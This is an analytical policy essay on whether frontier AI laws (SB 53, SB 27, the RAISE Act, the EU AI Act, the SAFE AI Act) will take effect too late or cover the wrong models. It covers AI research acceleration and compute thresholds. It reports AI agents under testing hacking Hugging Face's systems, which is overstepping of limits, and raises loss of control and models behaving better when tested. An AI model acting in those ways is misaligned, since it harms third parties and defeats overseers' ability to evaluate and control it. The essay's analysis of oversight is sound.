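# Objections that frontier AI laws will be outdated before they take effect, and the replies

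## The laws in dispute and four ways a law can become outdated

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of AI law that covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. Frontier laws address a few very large harms that could result from building or releasing a model at all, whereas most AI law concerns particular uses, such as screening job applicants or making fake images of real people. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several American states have adopted or proposed frontier laws. A recurring objection is that AI changes so fast that these laws will take effect too late, miss the models that matter or require the wrong things.

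American legislators agree fairly closely on what they want to prevent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that every American bill it examined covers three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most of the bills also cover loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot stop. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

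Two events in 2026 made these dangers less hypothetical. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own across the major operating systems. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing.

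### How a frontier law works

A frontier law must pick out its models before anyone knows how dangerous they are. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legal duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). The European threshold for the strictest duties is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that. Using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. Several laws add a test of the developer's revenue or spending to spare small companies.

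Compute became the usual test because developers can measure it in advance, but it is only a stand-in for capability. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by spending more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Running a model longer on a hard problem may produce a better answer, but a training compute threshold does not count that extra computation.

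The most common duty is to write a safety framework, a document in which the developer states how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. CSIS found that the frameworks it compared converge on four measures: having such a document, publishing it (often with parts blacked out), assessing the model's risks and taking steps to reduce them. Laws differ more over when the duties begin. Some apply from public release, while others also cover a developer's internal use of a model, which may start well before release. Internal use has become more contentious because developers now use their models for AI research. If AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, much of the risk could arise before a model is released.

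A law's duties begin to bind on its effective date, which often falls long after the vote. Before or after that date, an agency may have to write the binding detail under powers the statute gives it, a process called rulemaking. One version of California's SB 1047, described in a 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have let a state body redefine which models the law covered, but only from 2027. At the federal level, much of the technical work would probably fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. CAISI already has agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test their models before release.

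### The measures

The ten measures below range from a 2023 presidential order to two California bills from December 2026. Where a law has several effective dates, "In effect" gives the date for its duties on frontier models.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Who it covers | Main duty | Introduced | Passed | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | President Trump revoked it | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Report training runs and safety-test results to the government | Signed 30 Oct 2023 | No vote needed | Oct 2023 to Jan 2025 |
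| SB 1047 (California) | Governor Newsom vetoed it in Sept 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that cost over $100 million in compute; also operators of computing clusters | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, yearly outside audit | Feb 2024 | Aug 2024 | Never |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the EU designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Apr 2021 | June 2024 | 2 Aug 2025; fines from 2 Aug 2026 |
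| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Jan 2025 | Sept 2025 | 1 Jan 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed Dec 2025, not yet in effect | Same compute and revenue figures as SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Mar 2025 | June 2025 | 1 Jan 2027 |
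| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Bill; sponsor has revised it | Largest developers, by research and development spending (July version) | Risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports (July version) | 23 July 2026 | No | No |
| MONITOR Act (federal) | Bill | Developers of advanced models | Obtain approval before releasing a model | About 1 Dec 2026 | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act (federal) | Discussion draft of 2 Dec 2026 | Frontier developers | Meet government safety standards, admit government evaluators | Not yet | No | No |
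| AB 1 (California) | Bill | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP; heaviest duties above $100 million a year in frontier research spending | Assess risks before internal use and release, admit state-assigned evaluators | 7 Dec 2026 | No | No |
| SB 27 (California) | Bill | Large frontier developers | Report monthly on use of compute, obey state limits on it | 7 Dec 2026 | No | No |

CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, but the law has applied to developers since January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation. Illinois also has a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours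 free markets, lists Illinois, California and New York as the three states that have legislated.

The FRONTIER Act has changed more than once. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft included three years of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The July bill kept a uniform national standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a survey in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the latest version, from Representative Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the other two federal proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, though Trahan's contains no binding federal safety standards. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

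SB 27 goes furthest beyond what legislators considered possible two years ago. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would let the state's emergency office cap the compute that developers spend on building more capable systems, delay internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of compute for reducing risk. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The SAFE AI draft would create a similar federal power by letting CAISI require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

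### Four separate claims

People who call a frontier AI law outdated may mean any of four things. They often make these claims together, but a law can be outdated in one way and not the others, and the remedies differ.

The lateness claim is that by the time a law takes effect, the harm it was meant to prevent has already happened, or the decisions it was meant to shape can no longer be changed. The incident-reporting duty in AB 1 is a small example. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a duty to report within 24 hours, in terms broad enough to cover the loss-of-control incidents of the previous summer. Applied to those incidents, the text covers the right company, includes a model still being tested, and requires something useful. But Bauer-Kahan introduced it in December, and it would have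 had to be in force in June to work for those incidents.

The coverage claim is that the law's test of who must comply misses the models that matter or catches models that do not. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had a special rule for distilled models, which developers make by training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. CSIS thinks the legislators probably had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model from January 2025. It also points out that an equally capable small model made by another technique would have escaped the rule. This gap would have existed even if the law had taken effect at once, applied from the first day of internal use and required exactly the right precautions. The legislators removed the rule. A law can also make the opposite error, because a model that costs a great deal to train can fall under the law and turn out to be harmless.

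A law can clearly apply to a developer and still require it to disclose too few kinds of incidents. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the Hugging Face attack, met SB 53's threshold for reporting to the government. Such narrow disclosure rules are a gap in coverage in a wider sense, and lowering the compute threshold would not fix them.

The stage claim is that the law regulates models at a stage where the risk no longer lies. Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a statute had required OpenAI and other developers to get government approval before releasing any frontier model, and nothing else, and that the approval tests were excellent. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so the statute would have required nothing until after the attack. The current bills differ on this point. According to Hashim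 and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment as well as before release.

The last claim, the practice claim, is that the law requires safety practices that will prove wrong. A statute might list the tests every developer must run, take effect promptly, cover every dangerous model and apply from the first internal use. If, a few years later, models could tell a test from ordinary work and behaved better in the test, developers would still have to run the tests, but passing them would be weak evidence of safety. The requirement could even do harm if it drew staff away from better methods or gave the public unwarranted confidence. An earlier effective date or a wider definition of a frontier model would not solve this problem.

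The claims affect one another in practice. A long gap between drafting and effective date gives a threshold or a list of tests more time to become outdated. But proving one claim does not prove the rest. For example, evidence that compute is a poor guide to danger weakens the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but not the case for requiring every developer above a certain level of spending to report incidents.

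### Two conclusions from one premise

Opponents of regulation conclude from rapid change that legislators should wait, or should leave the field to general law, such as the rules on negligence, fraud and computer crime. Set out in full, their argument has four steps:

1. AI will change greatly between the drafting of a law and its application.
2. A law that fits today's AI will therefore fit badly when it applies.
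3. A badly fitting law does real damage, through the cost of compliance, false reassurance and the difficulty of repeal.
4. Waiting costs less than that, because serious harm in the meantime is unlikely or because general law can deal with it.

Only the first step of the argument is about how fast AI develops. The argument also depends on the fourth step, which most supporters of regulation reject.

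Some people on this side are motivated mainly by concerns other than obsolescence. According to CSIS, the Trump administration opposes state AI laws because of fears of overregulation and the race with China. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. People can support a moratorium because AI changes rapidly or because they want one set of rules.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, came closer to the objection itself when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He wrote that a framework for AI must "keep pace with the technology itself", in a veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes in its analysis of SB 53. He also made the coverage claim, arguing that a bill aimed at the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state controlled AI, when smaller, specialised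 models might prove as dangerous or more so. Read literally, this argument is that the bill covered too little. Newsom did not conclude that the state should stay out, and he commissioned a report on frontier AI policy and signed SB 53 a year later.

Supporters start from the same premise and conclude that the law should be faster, stronger or more flexible. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, wanted Congress to act "before this technology outruns us" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act to the other two federal proposals, but call its 18-month delay for most measures its biggest problem. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced SB 27, goes further and says that if AI is "just moving too fast", the law should be able to slow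 it. Representative Sara Jacobs stresses flexibility, describing the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

These supporters do not all want the same law, and some of their conclusions conflict. A legislature can often act faster by passing something modest. AEI favours light legislation and would have legislators begin with mandatory transparency, because it thinks AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That answers the practice claim fairly well, since a duty to publish one's methods does not dictate what those methods are. It is less satisfactory to someone who expects a catastrophe that disclosure would not prevent.

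Both sides can also appeal to general law. Bonta insists that existing laws apply to new technology, and his suit against OpenAI applies them. An opponent of frontier bills could cite the suit as evidence that no special statute is necessary, but Bonta himself is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27. Such a suit comes after the harm. That delay may be tolerable when one company has hacked another, but would be much less so for a biological weapon.

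The shared premise of fast change does not decide between the two groups because it strengthens both the case for acting now and the case for waiting. Suppose a legislature can act now or wait two years. If it acts now, it has to live with whatever misfit develops between the law and the technology, and if it waits, it has to live with the harm that even an ill-fitting law would have prevented in those two years. Faster change increases the misfit, but it also makes dangerous capabilities more likely to arrive within the two years. Which case gains more depends on how severe and how reversible the harm is, how much of it an imperfect law would stop, and how easily legislators could amend that law later.

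The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 in *RTFB* (2026), but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He does not claim that this danger has gone away, but he now sees more risk in waiting because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year off. Someone who shares his worry about bad implementation but thinks self-improvement is decades away could reasonably oppose the bill.

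Some of the four claims also support delay better than others. If a threshold covers the wrong models, or if nobody yet knows which safety practices work, another year of evidence may produce a better law. But waiting cannot help if the objection is that the law will come too late. An opponent who relies on that objection has to make the harder argument that no law could arrive in time, however quickly legislators moved, or that general law will already address the problem.

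## Whether the law will apply too late

The lateness claim rests on three premises:

1. The duties in a frontier law begin long after legislators draft it.
2. AI will change greatly in that interval.
3. The harms that the law is meant to prevent may happen, or become irreversible, before the duties bind.

Even if all three are true, the law could still be worth passing. It would be useless only if nothing else protected the public before it took effect and there was little left for it to do afterward. Most replies deny one of these conditions. How strong those replies are depends on how long the delay is and how fast AI research is moving.

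### How long the wait is

Most frontier AI laws take effect well after they are drafted, but the delays vary widely. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties on frontier models began more than four years later. New York's RAISE Act will have taken 22 months from introduction to effective date. California's SB 53 took about a year, including less than four months after the legislature passed it. SB 53 could start quickly partly because it requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks, so no agency had to write standards first.

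The SAFE AI Act would require much more of developers and government, and its draft gives them more time. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the new Congress moved unusually fast and the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the Secretary could halt a dangerous model that spring. Most other measures would begin in September 2028, 21 months after the sponsors published the draft. Hashim and colleagues call 18 months "a very, very long wait" given how fast AI advances.

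The drafters control only those 18 months of the delay. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 senators of both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to election security and the budget as unfinished business. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of Congress: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." If Warner is right, the first serious harm will come before the law whatever effective date the drafters choose, though having a finished draft would still shorten the wait afterward.

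SB 27 would move much faster. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, set out its timetable. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. From 1 April 2027, two limits would apply to any developer that has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year:

- A compute cap would limit the share of its computing power that the developer could spend on frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
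- A deployment lag would bar the developer from using a new model to automate that research until a set time after the model last changed. The developer could still test the model, serve it to customers and use it for safety work.

From July 2027 the state's emergency office could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Independent verification of developers' compute reports would start only on 1 October 2028, so for the first 18 months developers would report on their own compliance with the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit them.

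Even the April date may be unrealistic. Senator Becker introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, so the legislature would have to pass it in under four months, whereas SB 53 took eight. Also, California statutes generally take effect on 1 January of the next year, unless two-thirds of each house passes them as urgency measures.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, the Secure AI Project, but they worry that it will provide "too little slowdown, too late". It may be too little because the bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag, and it exempts research done with smaller models. It may be too late because they think a "superhuman AI researcher" could arrive soon after the cap begins. This is roughly an AI that can do the work of the best human researchers, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Daniel Kokotajlo,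 who leads the group, has a median date of May 2027, a month after the cap would begin, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. They think the bill might gain a year or so, and call that estimate quite optimistic.

Lawmakers can also delay a law's requirements after passing it. The AI Act's duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to postpone them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The Commission said that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready and that many member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to those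 two dates.

The duties on frontier models kept their start date of August 2025, but the code of practice that explains them came out only three weeks beforehand, more than two months late. The duties that were delayed were those that depended on standards and authorities that did not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act would have the same weakness, since it would require models to meet safety standards that the government has not yet written.

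### How fast AI research is moving

Few people on either side doubt that AI will change greatly in 18 months. One example is CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark 15 months later. A law that named CORE-Bench as a warning sign, but took effect 18 months after it passed, would have started after the test stopped being informative.

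The objection is harder to answer if AI progress is speeding up because AI now does much of the research. At a steady pace, legislators can use the last 18 months to estimate how much will change in the next 18. If progress is speeding up, that estimate will be too low, and a delay that seemed tolerable when they drafted the law may prove too long.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public should be able to follow three measurements: the share of research that AI leads, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how a company divides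 its compute.

If researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish, AI could lead a quarter of the work but shorten the total time by much less than a quarter. Still, AI's share of the work has risen steeply since February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

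METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It then compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose on an index of capabilities before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

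The figure depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the rate is about twice the old one, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

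AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR measured something narrower, scores on well-specified tasks, and considers their link to wider real-world ability uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check the central conclusion because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down.

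Legislators therefore get much of their evidence late as well. In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looks only at released models can still argue that, apart from one jump with Mythos, the rate of progress has not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

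Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When one model scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. METR and DeepMind studied different companies with different indices, so both findings may be correct, but a statute has to set one effective date for both companies.

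Whether a doubling leads to something much faster depends on whether it compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it could. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument begins with a calculation of how much AI must already be helping researchers:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. In a simple case, each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in all. If the total doubles to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, so progress in methods has tripled. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
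2. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have risen by the square of that range, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

If AI already multiplies researchers' work tenfold, better AI could multiply it again, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra acknowledges that this estimate is fragile. For example, if experiments matter more than labour, extra labour achieves less and the process compounds more slowly. Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold gain. But in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and judged that it provided little evidence about risk, partly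 because respondents to such surveys find it hard to give calibrated answers. Recent forecasts have underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates. The Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The milestone is far broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and the Institute's milestone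 much later, but only if they also expected the research to hit obstacles that the AI researchers could not quickly overcome.

Set beside these forecasts, the legal dates run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2026 | White House deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors |
| 1 Jan 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect |
| 1 Apr 2027 | SB 27's compute cap and deployment lag would begin |
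| May 2027 | Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher |
| July 2027 | SB 27's further state powers would begin |
| Later in 2027 | Medians of the other authors among Lifland and colleagues |
| Sept 2028 | Most SAFE AI Act measures would begin, if the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027 |
| 1 Oct 2028 | Independent verification under SB 27 would begin |
| 2047 and 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute medians for AI that outperforms professionals |

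### Whether the harm comes first

None of these forecasts predicts harm. Harm could come before AI becomes a superhuman researcher, for example if a model helped someone attack a power grid, or some time afterward. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The evidence that research is accelerating is thus much stronger than the evidence that a catastrophe is near.

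The attack on Hugging Face happened before legislators had introduced any of the current federal bills. But Hugging Face still exists, California has sued, and a law passed now could make the next such attack less likely. Delay matters most when a harm cannot be undone, such as deaths from a biological weapon, or when it makes the law unenforceable. Recursive self-improvement might make a law unenforceable if, by the time it took effect, AI systems were designing their successors in ways that people could no longer follow or stop.

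The forecasts matter a great deal for that kind of harm. If people have until the 2040s, a law that starts in September 2028 has almost two decades to work, and 18 months of preparation does little harm. If Kokotajlo's median is about right, the main duties of the SAFE AI Act would begin more than a year after AI could do the best researchers' jobs.

However, Kokotajlo's median forecast of May 2027 leaves a 50% chance that the milestone comes later, so even on that forecast, SB 27's limits are more likely than not to begin before it. A law that starts in September 2028 is less likely to be in time, but it still would be if progress is enough slower than Kokotajlo expects. People who expect the milestone soon therefore have reason to want an earlier date, but only a weak reason to oppose a late law if an earlier one isn't available.

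### What can act before the main duties begin

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors already have a partial answer in the emergency halting orders, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes as "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But the Secretary would have to know about the danger first. The bill's outline includes a duty to report incidents, but unless that duty is among the few measures that start early, the Secretary would depend for 18 months on CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, developers' reports to California, and the press. An official in Washington might well not have heard of the agents that attacked Hugging Face until after the attack.

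Halting orders also suit some dangers better than others. An official can order a developer to switch off a model that is breaking into other companies' systems. But when AI research speeds up month by month, there may be no single model that poses an immediate danger, even if the whole process does. SB 27's cap and lag suit this case better because they apply without anyone declaring an emergency. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to slow research immediately, and the lag to matter more after AI has fully automated research.

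Legislators can also phase in duties according to how much preparation each needs. A developer can report an incident within days of a law's passage, but a government evaluator cannot apply a safety standard that nobody has written. The SAFE AI draft phases in its duties crudely, with one power taking effect at the start and most of the rest 18 months later. SB 27 has more stages, but its limits take effect well before the means of checking them.

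The executive branch can act without waiting for a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. They also say that the MONITOR Act, by requiring approval before release, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, the government already exercises some of the control that the bill would create. This executive action, along with SB 53 and the AI Act, which already bind developers, weakens the assumption that nothing protects the public until a new law takes effect. But a president can cancel a predecessor's orders, as happened to Executive Order 14110 after 15 months.

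Developers can also give outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's eleven weeks there show how much such access can reveal, but also that the company sets its limits. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Voluntary access therefore produced no verified figure for that division, which is the kind SB 27 would regulate.

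Finally, a law that takes effect too late for one generation of models still applies to the next. Time before passage can also improve a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and the Parliament and the member states added them during the negotiations. By the time those rules took effect, they covered models that did not exist at the time of the proposal. This is a good answer to the objection that AI will look different in 18 months, since the law will apply to the AI of that time.

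If the shortest forecasts are right, the law would apply too late to address the harms that worry people most, because the models of late 2028 would already be products of the process it was supposed to govern. The argument that an agency needs time to prepare would also fail, because the agency would be preparing for a situation that had already passed. Phasing in the law would help only if the early stages included actual limits on research, as they do in SB 27. Emergency orders and executive action could still arrive in time, but officials would have to recognise the danger from incomplete evidence and be willing to stop a leading American company.

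### What a shorter wait costs

The SAFE AI Act's 18 months would give the government time to write safety standards, recruit evaluators and place them inside the companies. METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, to answer essentially one question about one cooperating company. That is not much labour, but few people can do it, and a new federal office would have to compete with the developers to hire them. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it.

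Haste also leaves gaps in the law. SB 27 leaves blank the cap, the lag, and the share of global revenue that would set its largest fines. Legislators can fill in these blanks quickly, but measuring compute is harder. Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to count them, so a developer could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. There would be no independent verification until October 2028, so nobody outside the company would be well placed to object before then. On these terms, a cap that starts in April 2027 might slow research much less than its date suggests.

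A regulator with a few weeks' experience could also make mistakes with a strong power. It might set the cap so low that it held back useful work, or halt a model on evidence that later proved mistaken. For this reason, Mowshowitz would not have endorsed SB 27 a year earlier, but he now accepts the risk. Someone who gives more weight to DeepMind's steady index than to METR's estimate could reasonably prefer the slower timetable. Representative Don Beyer, another sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants Congress to act "swiftly" and to "get it right", but those aims conflict when Congress chooses an effective date.

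They conflict less over information than over standards and limits. A duty to send incident reports to the Commerce Department could begin at the same time as the halting power. Developers already have to file such reports in California, so the extra burden would be small. The federal duty would need a broader definition of an incident than SB 53's, which may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. With that change, the Secretary would have reports to act on during the 18 months before the rest of the law applied.

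## Why a fixed compute threshold ages

A law that starts on time can still cover the wrong models. Brookings notes that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, so it was nearly two years old when California adopted it. Over time, better methods can let developers build dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, while cheaper computing can bring ordinary models above it. Legislators cannot correct both errors by changing the number, because they would have to lower it to cover the dangerous models and raise it to exempt the ordinary ones.

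### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, supports the measure mainly on the grounds that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it acts in ways nobody intended.

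Their other reasons are practical. Compute is easy to calculate. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations. A developer has to reserve the chips before it can start, so it knows early that it will cross the threshold, and a regulator can ask for notice then. Nobody can test what a model can do before it exists or count its users before it is released.

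The cost of compute also rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold exempts most small companies without the legislature having to define a small company. Heim and Koessler add that developers cannot easily evade the threshold, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. But that relationship holds only for a given set of methods, and methods change while a law is in force.

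### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by a factor g each year. If legislators set a threshold T0 to catch every model with at least that capability, then after t years developers can reach the same capability with only

T0 / g^t

operations. The table applies this to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP over 18 months, the delay that the SAFE AI draft allows for most of its measures. The last column gives the time that legislators would gain by cutting the threshold to a tenth, which is the t that solves g^t = 10.

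| Yearly factor g | Compute for the same capability after 18 months | Time gained by a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 60 | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the threshold would have to fall to about a fifth of its original level in 18 months to keep covering the same capability. Between the executive order of October 2023 and the signing of SB 53, the required compute would have fallen by a factor of about 8 if g was 3, and about 31 if g was 6. California would have needed a threshold between 3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to cover the same capabilities as the order.

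However, the formula holds capability constant, while legislators care about danger, so it shows that a threshold has become too high only if the threshold was about right to begin with. The officials who chose 10^26 in 2023 could not know at what capability a model becomes dangerous. If they set the threshold well below that point, algorithmic progress at first only reduced their safety margin. That margin was probably generous, since a model built with 10^26 FLOP and the methods of 2023 would be unremarkable today. Mythos makes it harder to believe that much of the margin remains.

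### Where the estimates of g come from

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate g at about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Models soon master any one test, so no single test can compare models from many years. Ho and colleagues therefore combined results from many tests into one scale, which places a model according to which tests it does well on and how hard those tests are. The scale let them compare how much compute models from different years had needed to reach the same point on it.

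Published estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from 3 to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is concerned with whether governments could still halt AI development if they chose to.

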